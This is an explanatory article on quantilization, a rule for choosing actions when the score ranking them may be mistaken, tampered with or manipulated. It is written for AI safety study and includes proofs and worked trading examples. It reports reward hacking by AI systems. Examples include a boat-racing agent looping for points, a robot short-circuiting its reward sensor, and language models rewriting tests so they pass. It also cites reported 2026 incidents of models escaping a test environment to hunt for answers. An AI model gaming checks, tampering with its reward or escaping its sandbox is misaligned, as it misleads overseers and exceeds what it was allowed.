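# Quantilization and bounded optimisation as defences against manipulated utility or feedback

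## Why maximising a flawed score selects its errors

Quantilization is a rule for choosing actions when the score that ranks them may be wrong. A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted body of ordinary behaviour, whereas a rational agent in the standard model takes whatever scores highest. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, set out the rule in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. It is one of several proposals for bounded optimisation, methods that deliberately stop short of the best available score. An older, related method is satisficing, which accepts any option that is good enough.

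### A trading agent

Taylor's example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* reproduces, is a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The system is the agent, and each thing it could do in the market is an action. A policy specifies an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every situation. The agent ranks its actions by a proxy, which is a number it can see, here the expected profit. True utility is how good an action really is by the designers' standards, which include profit and everything else they care about, such as whether other people keep their pensions. The hidden cost of an action is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility. The base distribution, written γ, describes behaviour that people already trust. A natural choice for γ is how likely a human trader is to take each action.

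The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars or the equivalent in harm.

| Action | Probability under γ | Proxy (profit) | Hidden cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Buy shares that look cheap after research | 40% | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Trade heavily on borrowed money | 19% | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Spread a false rumour about a company | 0.9% | 20 | 60 | −40 |
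| Bet on a crash, then set one off | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

An auditor who watched ordinary trading would see the first three rows 99% of the time and would conclude that profit is an excellent guide to true utility, since the two always rise together in those rows. A maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest proxy score, would choose the last row every time and lose 900 million, whereas human traders take that action only once in a thousand draws. Plain imitation, which means drawing from γ without any selection, has an average true utility of about 2.5 million, even with the occasional rumour and crash.

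An action can rank first because it is very good or because its score is badly inflated, and you can't tell which from the ranking. Honest profit is limited, so if the errors in the score can be much larger, or have no limit, the top-ranked action will usually be one with a badly inflated score.

### Goodhart's law at the extreme

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the mildest, called regressional, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for the gap between proxy and goal, so the winner will be somewhat worse than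 its score. This happens with every inexact measure, but on its own it leads only to disappointment, because the winner is still better than average.

The extremal variety of Goodhart's law is the dangerous one here. Situations in which the proxy takes an extreme value may be quite unlike those in which anyone checked that it worked. When errors in the score can be larger than real differences in merit, the higher a score is, the more likely it is that an error produced it.

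How much harm follows depends on the tails, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the true goal plus an independent discrepancy. (The discrepancy is the same as the hidden cost, except that it can also be negative in some of their cases.) They keep only the top fraction of options by score and ask what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks. If the goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves, the goal keeps improving, although the score slowly becomes a worse guide among the remaining options. If the goal instead has a ceiling and the discrepancy follows a power law, under which huge errors are rare but far from negligible, the goal improves at first and then falls until the selected options are on average no better than options picked at random.

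The fall comes from a property of power laws. If an error is at least x, its expected size is x + x/(β − 2), where β, which is above 3 in their model, sets how fast the tail thins out. The expected excess over x therefore grows with x. An option with true value g needs an error of at least m − g to clear a high bar m, so if it does clear the bar, its expected score is m + (m − g)/(β − 2). This decreases as g increases, so among the options above the bar, those with the lowest true value have the highest expected scores.

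El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule suits heavy-tailed errors and a bounded goal, but it can be far too cautious elsewhere. In one of their examples, the goal has its own power-law tail, and selection becomes harmful only when it is as narrow as about one option in four million.

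It is also optimistic to assume that the goal and the error are independent. Without that assumption, El-Mhamdi and Hoang can construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same modest variance at every level of the goal, yet selecting on the score drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. It is enough for the worst outcomes to have the thickest error tails. The trading table somewhat resembles this case, since the profit figure leaves out the damage done by the most harmful actions.

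Hard optimisation need not end badly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that when the goal and the error follow bell curves, even if they depend on each other, pushing the score up without limit also pushes the goal up without limit, provided the goal varies more than the error. They call this the benign form of the law. If the error is independent and has a quarter of the goal's variance, their formula implies that the goal's value is still about 80% of an extreme score. In a second, heavy-tailed example, where small goals are tied to large errors, the same pressure drives the goal to its minimum. It is hard for a designer to know which case applies, because hardly anyone has observed the events in the tails, and a record of ordinary trading contains almost no information about them.

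### Three ways for a score to go wrong

The first is an honest mistake in the objective. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish, but the designers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

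A designer who scores an agent on profit makes the same kind of mistake, by omission. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a model from economics in which good work has many dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the agent has limited effort to spend. Under their assumptions, the agent puts too little effort into every dimension the evaluation leaves out, and patching the evaluation helps only with the dimensions the patch adds. The result concerns neglect, which is milder than a market crash, but it explains why errors of omission keep coming back.

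A second possibility is that the agent can tamper with its own reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The trading agent could do the equivalent if it had write access to the ledger that records its profits.

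*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test environment in which language models can raise a proxy score without doing the task. A model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checks its answer in another, and it may edit both. The proxy is whether the test passes. The researchers could check the arithmetic directly, but they kept that result out of training. When they trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. They then took models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples, some 1.2% of which contained cheating, before applying the same reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then cheated 96.3% of the time when it gave its most probable answer, nearly always by rewriting the test so that it reported success. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same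 examples, and its cheating rate stayed near zero.

The third source is an outsider who plants inflated scores or false feedback. A fraudster might drive up the quoted price of a worthless share so that buying it looks like the day's most profitable trade. Manheim and Garrabrant call these failures adversarial, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise the possibility that an attacker could feed in data designed to thicken the tail of the error distribution. A maximiser is easy to attack because one planted score of 101 in the table above would decide what the agent does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, points out that adversaries have reason to wait until the tests are over, so testing may give little warning.

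An engineer would normally want to know which of these had happened, since the repairs differ. Everitt and colleagues propose treating misspecified objectives, faulty sensors and hijacked signals as one problem, which they call reward corruption. The agent has to earn a high true reward even though its reward data may be corrupt. They stress that this is harder than coping with noise. Noise averages out over many readings, but the boat got its inflated score on every lap.

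The same view applies to quantilization and extends to errors caused by an outsider, because the method assumes nothing about why a score is wrong. The figure of 100 in the last row of the table may come from designers who forgot about crashes, from an agent that edited its ledger, or from a fraudster. In each case a human trader takes that action once in a thousand draws, and the defence depends on that frequency. It therefore assumes that whoever corrupted the score has not also corrupted γ.

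### Reward hacking in 2026

Developers call exploiting a flawed score "reward hacking"; NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as convergence on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI community website, to look for answers to a cybersecurity problem.

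Reward-hacking rates now differ widely between models. In December Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of AI hazards that includes a reward-hacking test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the lowest rate was 0.8% across 25 scenarios, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the highest rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at a 0.8% rate, an agent has a better than even chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, if each opportunity is independent.

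*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers five sets of agent tasks and finds that hacking generally became more common with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Those rates depend partly on how many loopholes the tasks contained, so the trend is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Most reward hacking so far has done little damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this could change as agents become more capable. They consider an agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. If the agent acts without any information, it is useless and harmless, as when a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there. If it knows the world thoroughly and optimises an objective unrelated to what people want, it may rearrange the world to suit that objective. Under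 their conditions, making full optimisation safe would require the designer to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. They also prove that constraining the agent's capabilities to the right degree avoids catastrophe and still produces something of value.

Their constraint limits what the agent can do, whereas quantilization limits how it chooses. MIRI describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* notes that part of the appeal is that a designer can trust a class of actions without having to trust any single action in it. The human traders in the table sometimes cause a crash, but so rarely that their conduct as a whole is tolerable. The agent should therefore stay near behaviour that people already know they can tolerate, and choose from the better part of it.

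## The sampling rule and its guarantee

Besides the base distribution γ and the proxy, a quantilizer needs a number q, which sets how much of γ counts as the better part. According to LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization*, Taylor described the rule in a forum post in September 2015 and gave a second account in January 2016. The results below concern a single decision; long runs of decisions raise additional problems.

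### The rule, step by step

A quantilizer with parameter q, or q-quantilizer for short, chooses as follows. The value of q is above 0 and at most 1.

1. Rank the actions by proxy, highest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Keep every action passed on the way. If the last one would take the total above q, keep only the part of its probability that brings the total to exactly q.
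4. Divide each kept probability by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one action at random.

Suppose there are five possible actions, with proxy scores from 1 to 5, and people mostly take the low-scoring ones.

| Proxy | Imitation (γ) | q = 0.25 | q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1 |
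| Average proxy | 2.02 | 3.48 | 4.2 | 5 |

At q = 0.1, the agent starts with the top action, which has a base probability of 0.02, and adds the next one, at 0.08. These total exactly 0.1, so it stops there, and dividing by 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. At q = 0.25, it needs another 0.15 after those two actions, which it takes from the 0.2 that belongs to the action scoring 3. Dividing the three amounts by 0.25 gives probabilities of 0.08, 0.32 and 0.6.

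The "top tenth" is a tenth of the probability in γ, which can be very different from a tenth of the list of actions. Once an action is in the kept part, its score no longer matters. At q = 0.1, the agent takes the action scoring 4 four times as often as the action scoring 5, in the same proportion as people do. Only the order of the scores matters, so a fraudster who raised the top score from 5 to 5 million would change nothing. The fraudster could still lift a low-ranked action into the kept part, but the agent would then take it with probability at most its base probability divided by q.

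Several actions may share the score at which the running total passes q. Taylor's 2015 definition divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ. If the action scoring 3 were two actions, with base probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, they would get 0.45 and 0.15 at q = 0.25. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a compact version of the definition, with the threshold set at the smallest score M for which the actions scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the same threshold but puts tied actions in an arbitrary order. The results proved below hold under any of these conventions.

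An agent can approximate this without a complete list of actions. It can draw a large sample from γ, score every draw and pick at random from the top-scoring tenth. A smaller q requires more scoring, and at q = 0.000001 the agent would have to score about a million draws for each one it kept. A designer might instead train the agent against a second system that bets on whether an action came from the agent or from γ. If that system must risk ten units to win one, it can profit only if some action is more than ten times as likely under the agent as under γ. LessWrong's page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair for small values of q.

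### The ratio limit

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. If the agent keeps a in full, Q(a) equals γ(a)/q. If a lies at the threshold, the agent keeps at most its whole base probability, so Q(a) can't be larger than that. For an action further down the list, Q(a) is zero. In every case

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q,

and the probability ratio Q(a)/γ(a) is therefore never more than 1/q.

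MIRI uses this property to answer a common objection to satisficing, that a satisficer could build a maximiser and leave the work to it. A quantilizer could do the same, but with at most 1/q times the probability under γ. If people would delegate to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000.

Taylor had earlier called the same quantity "bits of unnaturalness" in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the largest probability ratio, so q = 0.25 allows two bits and q = 0.1 about 3.3. Taylor's example is a machine that assembles burritos atom by atom, using a distribution of designs learned from examples. The machine may be able to print only some of these designs, and it samples from those alone. If one ordinary burrito in eight is printable, the restriction amounts to three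 bits, and no design becomes more than eight times as likely as before. If printable designs are extremely rare, they might all be dangerous, in which case the machine would be certain to print a dangerous one.

The largest ratio is a stricter measure than an average one. A comment on the post suggests that it is harder to exploit than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the agent's own choices. If an agent takes an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under γ 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally, its divergence from γ is only about 0.12 bits, although the action has become 10,000 times more likely.

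### From probabilities to costs

Now give every action a cost c(a) that is never negative. Expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost. Multiplying both sides of the ratio limit by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of imitation, so at most ten times at q = 0.1 and a hundred times at q = 0.01. The proof requires non-negative costs because multiplying by a negative cost would reverse the inequality.

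The inequality holds for every non-negative cost function c, including ones the designers never thought of. Hidden cost is the obvious choice for c. Taylor also suggests how much worse an action turns out than doing nothing.

If the top action in the example above has a cost of 100 and the others have none, imitation has an expected cost of 2, because it takes that action 2% of the time. The expected cost is 8 for a quantilizer at q = 0.25, 20 at q = 0.1, and 100 for a maximiser. Both quantilizers reach their limits, which are four and ten times the cost of imitation, so no tighter limit could hold for every cost function. A quantilizer's expected cost can be below its limit when a different action carries the cost. For example, if the action scoring 3 has the cost of 100 instead, the expected cost is 20 for imitation, 60 for a quantilizer at q = 0.25, and zero at q = 0.1.

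A very small q turns the rule into maximisation within the support. If people take the top action with probability 0.02, an agent with q below 0.02 always takes it. The action's probability ratio is then 50, and lowering q further doesn't raise it because a probability can't exceed 1. If people almost never take the top action, the ratio can be very large.

If k is the average hidden cost under γ, the cost limit also gives a floor for true utility:

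expected true utility ≥ expected proxy − k/q.

Carey describes the requirement on k as adequate demonstration. A teacher may leave something out of the stated objective if the teacher's own behaviour shows it. For example, the designers of the boat-racing agent gave no penalty for ramming other boats. If human players seldom ram other boats, the average hidden cost from ramming is small under γ and may still be tolerable after it is divided by q.

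The limit on expected harm does not protect benefits, however. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a remote side effect worth 1,000 and the other half have one worth −1,000. Under imitation, the side effects average zero. A rule that picked only from the bad half would lose 1,000 on average, even though it would make no action more than twice as likely and would raise expected harm only from 500 to 1,000. Taylor raised this problem in the burrito post, where the side effects are butterfly effects on the course of history and a single bit of unnaturalness is enough to lose all the good ones. A reader of that post made the related complaint that a limit on loss does not limit how much utility the agent forgoes. The floor above avoids this problem only by assuming that the proxy never understates true utility, which rules out low-scoring actions that are actually very good.

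### Why no other rule gets more from the same limit

Imitation also satisfies the cost limit, but it gains nothing from the proxy. Taylor's optimality proof starts from the limit and shows that no rule satisfying it can gain more than quantilizing does.

Let P be any rule for choosing actions whose expected cost never exceeds 1/q times that of imitation, whatever the non-negative cost function. Suppose P broke the ratio limit at some action a*, so that P(a*) > γ(a*)/q. Choose a cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else. The expected cost of imitation is then γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. The expected cost of P is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is greater than 1/q. That contradicts the assumption about P, so P must obey the ratio limit at every action. (If γ(a*) is zero, a cost of 1 at a* is enough, since imitation never pays it and P sometimes does. Actions outside the support are therefore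 off limits.)

The agent now has to maximise the average proxy score while giving each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. In the example with q = 0.25, these limits are 0.08 for the action scoring 5, 0.32 for the one scoring 4 and 0.8 for the one scoring 3. The agent should give the first two actions their full limits and put the remaining 0.6 on the third. If it used a worse action while a better one was below its limit, it could raise the average by moving probability to the better one. A quantilizer assigns probability in exactly this way, filling the highest-scoring actions first.

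Carey's version of the theorem applies to any rule that samples only from the support of the base distribution. If the largest ratio of the rule's probabilities to the base probabilities is 1/q, the q-quantilizer has at least as high an expected proxy value as the rule and at least as good a guarantee.

This is why discarding the highest-scoring actions, or always taking the action at the 99th percentile, is no better than quantilizing, even though the highest scores are the most suspect. In the example, always taking the second-best action gives a proxy of 4 and a probability ratio of 1/0.08, or 12.5. A quantilizer with q = 0.08 has the same largest ratio and a higher average proxy of 4.25. An agent that ignores the top 2% of γ and samples from the next 10% has an average proxy of 3.8, against 4.2 for the ordinary quantilizer with the same limit of ten on the ratio.

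The comparison assumes that the designer knows nothing about where the errors are. The forum discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* points out that other assumptions give different answers. If the proxy gets worse quickly enough towards the top, cutting off the top can be optimal. If the designer knows the exact distributions of true utility and of heavy-tailed error, they can calculate the best percentile and take that action every time. A designer with this knowledge would hardly need a quantilizer, but the calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions.

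### A game against an adversary

Taylor's 2016 post reaches the same rule from a different starting point. The agent knows the proxy, but all it knows about true utility is that it differs from the proxy by at most k on average under γ. The agent fixes its probabilities first. An adversary, who represents the agent's ignorance, then sees them and chooses the true utility function within this bound that gives the agent the worst expected result. The agent wants that worst result to be as good as possible.

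The budget counts underestimates as well as overestimates, but the adversary never spends anything on an underestimate, since that could only help the agent. Its best move is to spend everything on the action with the largest probability ratio. If that action has base probability γ(a), the adversary can overstate its utility by k/γ(a). The agent takes the action with probability P(a) and loses k × P(a)/γ(a) on average. Its guaranteed true utility is therefore

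expected proxy − k × largest probability ratio.

For any given ratio, quantilizing gives the highest expected proxy value, so the agent does best by quantilizing with some value of q. The table shows the guarantees in the five-action example for three error budgets. A budget of 2 corresponds to the earlier cost of 100 on the top action.

| Rule | Expected proxy | Largest ratio | Guarantee, k = 0.2 | Guarantee, k = 2 | Guarantee, k = 3 |
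|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 2.02 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.02 | −0.98 |
| q = 0.25 | 3.48 | 4 | 2.68 | −4.52 | −8.52 |
| q = 0.1 | 4.2 | 10 | 2.2 | −15.8 | −25.8 |
| Maximiser | 5 | 50 | −5 | −95 | −145 |

When the errors are small, moderate selection has a better guarantee than imitation or maximisation. For k = 0.2, the best value of q is 0.3, which gives a guarantee of 2.73. At k = 2, any selection makes the guarantee worse, and at k = 3 even imitation may do net harm.

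Taylor therefore gives the agent the option of doing nothing, which has a true utility of zero. The agent may act with any probability, and its overall guarantee is that probability times the guarantee from acting. It should therefore act for certain if the guarantee from acting is positive and otherwise do nothing. Where no score is negative, as here, some value of q gives a positive guarantee only if the average proxy under γ is greater than k. The cut-off in the example is 2.02. If the errors are as large on average as the scores, no choice of q will make the agent worth running. This assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which is reasonable for a trader who can sit out a day but much less so for an autopilot.

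*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a similar worst-case idea to reinforcement learning. The method estimates how often the current policy takes each action in each situation, constructs the worst-case reward for that pattern of behaviour, and updates the policy to do better under that reward. The paper's theorem guarantees that training approaches a point where small adjustments bring no further gain. This is weaker than Taylor's exact solution, but the problem is much larger than Taylor's, which is a single choice from a list.

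### Why the agent has to randomise

Suppose there are a million equally likely actions. An agent that always takes the same one has a probability ratio of a million, and the adversary can make it lose a million times k. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 spreads its choice over 10,000 actions. If the adversary makes any one of them harmful, the agent takes it with probability 1 in 10,000, so the expected loss is 100 times k. With a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, any single action can have a base probability of zero. Carey notes that the loss from a fixed choice then has no upper limit. The same is true of methods that add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy and then take the action with the highest total, because they also select a single action.

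The adversary may know the agent's probabilities, but it must choose which actions to spoil before the draw. An honest mistake in the objective automatically meets this condition, because the designers made the mistake before the agent chose anything. An attacker who could predict the agent's random numbers could spoil the very action about to be drawn.

If the agent knew its true utility function, randomising could never beat the best action, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* concludes that an agent with a single utility function would have a reason to remove its own randomness if it became able to rewrite itself, so a quantilizer might turn itself into a maximiser. To avoid this, the post proposes giving the agent a set of possible utility functions and having it judge each probability distribution over actions by the lowest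 expected utility that any function in the set gives it.

A mixture of actions can then have a better guarantee than any single action in it. Take two equally common actions, each with a score of 4, and an error budget of 1. The adversary can lower the true utility of either action by 2, so a fixed choice guarantees only 2. Tossing a coin guarantees 3 on average. An agent that judges its options by these guarantees has no reason to stop tossing the coin, however capable it becomes.

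One commenter on the post disliked making safety depend on randomness and worried that planning for the worst case reintroduces maximisation. The commenter wondered whether planning for the worst 10% of possible utility functions would do instead. Another argued that most of the difficulty lies in finding a base distribution for which the error budget holds. On this view, if the budget does hold, any plan that builds a harmful maximiser must already be very rare under γ, so an ordinary quantilizer will seldom choose it.

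## How the safe fraction depends on the share of bad actions

A designer who wants to run a quantilizer has to choose q. The ratio limit turns this into a question about how often people do something bad. Divide the actions into acceptable and bad ones, and let ε be the bad share, meaning the probability that one draw from γ is bad. A quantilizer takes each bad action with at most 1/q times its base probability. Adding up over all the bad actions gives

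probability of a bad action ≤ ε/q.

If the designer will accept a risk of at most r in one decision, then ε/q must be no larger than r, so

q ≥ ε/r.

For example, if people do something bad once in a thousand draws and the designer tolerates a risk of 1%, q must be at least 0.1. When q is ε or smaller, the limit is 100% or more and guarantees nothing. Since q can't exceed 1, no choice of q can guarantee a risk below ε. A quantilizer may be safer than the people it draws on if their bad actions score poorly, but a designer who distrusts the scores can't rely on that.

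### A thousand actions, two of them bad

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the two bad ones have the highest scores. The bad share is 0.2%.

| Rule | Actions kept | Bad actions kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| q = 0.1 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| q = 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| q = 0.002 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Both bad actions stay in the kept part down to q = 0.002, while the harmless actions around them drop out. *Embedded Agency* compares this to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick from a large heap is very likely to be fine, but someone who optimises as hard as possible may be choosing from only bad apples.

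The safety margin is q/ε, the number of times the bad actions would fit into the kept part. It is 50 at q = 0.1 and 5 at q = 0.01. The highest possible risk is one divided by the margin, so a margin of 5 allows up to one bad decision in five. Underestimating ε by a factor of five raises this risk as much as setting q five times too small.

The table shows the worst possible ranking. If the bad actions ranked 50th and 500th instead, the risk would be 1% at q = 0.1 and zero at q = 0.01.

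### What manipulation can and can't do

Suppose the other 998 actions have accurate scores and true utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two bad actions start at the bottom of the list. At q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the best 100 harmless actions, whose average utility is about 0.95. If a fraudster inflates the scores of the bad actions until they rank first and second, the two weakest of those 100 harmless actions drop out, and the chance of picking a bad action rises from zero to 2%.

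The fraudster can't raise the risk further by changing scores, because the two bad actions already have the highest probability they can get. To raise it, the fraudster would have to increase ε by turning harmless actions into bad ones, perhaps by rerouting a payment that people make every day. With 50 bad actions at the top of the list, the risk at q = 0.1 would be 50%, and with 100 the agent would always choose a bad one.

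An attacker can also push scores down. If a competitor gives the better half of the harmless actions the lowest scores, the agent fills its top hundred from the other half. The bad actions still take up at most two places, so the risk stays at or below 2%. But the harmless actions it chooses are now worth about 0.45 on average, below the 0.5 that imitation would get by ignoring the scores. If the competitor reversed the whole ranking of harmless actions, the average would fall to about 0.05. Suppressing good scores can therefore make a quantilizer nearly useless without raising the limit on risk, although scores that understate value are a problem for guarantees about true utility.

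### From counting bad actions to weighing them

Counting bad actions ignores how much harm each one does. In the trading example at the start, the false rumour and the crash together have a bad share of 1%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does one or the other 10% of the time. A designer might accept that rate if rumours were the only bad action, but the crash happens 1% of the time and costs 900 million. This brings the average true utility down to −7.2 million, compared with about 2.5 million for imitation.

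The average hidden cost k accounts for severity. *Embedded Agency* suggests choosing an acceptable level for the limit k/q and solving for q. This leaves open what level is acceptable, which the designer can settle by choosing q to maximise the guaranteed true utility, the average proxy of the kept part minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the average proxy and k/q.

Take scores that are uniform between 0 and 1 under γ. The top fraction q then has scores from 1 − q to 1, with an average of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. Its derivative with respect to q is −1/2 + k/q², which is zero when

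q = √(2k).

At that value the two deductions are equal, and the guarantee is 1 − √(2k). If k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guaranteed value is 0.9, compared with 0.495 for imitation.

| q | Average proxy | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
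| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.1 | 0.875 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.002 | 0.999 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Doubling or halving the best q lowers the guarantee by only 0.025, so the choice doesn't have to be exact. A q that is much too large still guarantees at least as much as imitation, but below q = 0.01 the guarantee is worse than imitation's and soon turns negative. A larger q is therefore the safer choice when the designer is unsure.

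Underestimating k has a similar effect. If the real k is 0.05, ten times the designer's estimate, then q = 0.1 guarantees 0.45, the same as imitation. The best q would have been about 0.32, with a guarantee of 0.68. The best q is proportional to the square root of k, so k has to fall by a factor of 100 for the best q to fall by a factor of 10. Everitt and colleagues find a similar square-root relationship when they set a reward threshold for an agent that may meet corrupt states.

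This also determines how much risk to accept, at least when all bad actions are equally harmful. If each does hidden harm L and the others do none, then k = εL, and the best q for uniform scores gives a risk of √(ε/(2L)). With two bad actions in a thousand and L = 2.5, that is the 2% in the earlier table. If L is 25, the risk should be about 0.6%, which means q = 0.32. If L is 250, the best choice is imitation, which has a risk of 0.2%, the lowest for any q.

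### Other score distributions, and when imitation wins

The square-root formula is specific to uniform scores, but a stopping rule works for any distribution. The rule goes down the ranking and adds actions as long as the next one's score is higher than the current guarantee. The guarantee is the total score of the kept actions, weighted by base probability, minus k, all divided by q. Like an average, it rises whenever a score above it is added. In the uniform example with k = 0.005, the score at the cut-off is 0.9, the same as the guarantee.

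In the trading table, k is 2.12 million. The rule keeps the crash, the rumour, the trades on borrowed money and the researched shares, which make up 60% of γ and guarantee 2.8 million. The index fund earns only 2 million, so the rule leaves it out. Using the profit figure improves on imitation by only about 0.3 million.

Selection helps more when a few actions score far above the rest. Suppose the scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above x is 1/x², so the average is 2. If k is 0.1, which is 5% of the average, the best q is 0.01 and the guarantee is 10. If the scores are uniform and k is again 5% of the average, the best q is about 0.22. The difference comes entirely from how the scores are distributed, since k already allows for the possibility that the highest ones are false.

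At the other extreme, if every action has the same score, selection gains nothing and can still concentrate the hidden cost. Imitation gives the best guarantee whenever k is at least the gap between the average and lowest scores under γ, because the stopping rule then makes even the lowest-scoring action worth adding. This threshold is 0.05 if scores are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and 0.5 if they are uniform between 0 and 1. In the second case, even imitation guarantees nothing once k reaches the threshold.

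Maximisation has the best guarantee when k is zero, provided the agent stays within the support of γ. When k is positive and the range of actions is continuous, the average proxy score grows more slowly than k/q as q shrinks, unless the average score under γ is infinite.

### How many clean samples it takes

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error. The obvious way is to draw actions from γ and have an auditor count the bad ones. But a small q is safe only if the share of bad actions is very small, and small shares are hard to measure. In the thousand-action example, an auditor who checked 300 draws would find no bad actions 55% of the time.

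Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. If the true rate is ε, the probability of seeing no cases in n independent draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives the 95% upper limit on the rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is small. At n = 10, the exact limit is 26% and 3/n is 30%.

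A quantilizer needs ε to be no more than q × r, so the number of clean samples must be about

n = 3/(q × r).

For q = 0.01 and a risk tolerance of 1%, ε must be at most one in 10,000, and showing this takes about 30,000 samples with no bad actions. At one minute per sample, the auditor would need 500 hours. With the same q, a tolerance of 0.1% would take 300,000 samples. With q = 0.1 and a tolerance of 1%, 3,000 samples are enough. A designer who has only 300 clean samples can't justify any selection at that tolerance, because the formula gives q = 1.

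These figures are for 95% confidence. If ε were exactly one in 10,000, all 30,000 samples would be clean about one time in twenty. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 46,000 samples. If one sampled action is bad, 95% confidence requires about 47,000 samples, and discarding the bad one to treat the run as clean would invalidate that confidence level.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the use of this rule in drug safety, points out that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The limit of 3/n depends only on how many people were in the trial. Likewise, a designer with a short audit may have to use a much larger q than necessary. The paper also notes that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups of patients, such as age groups. For a trading agent, the groups might be calm markets and panics. If only 300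 of the 30,000 samples come from panics, the upper limit on ε in a panic is 1%, even if none of the 30,000 samples contains a bad action.

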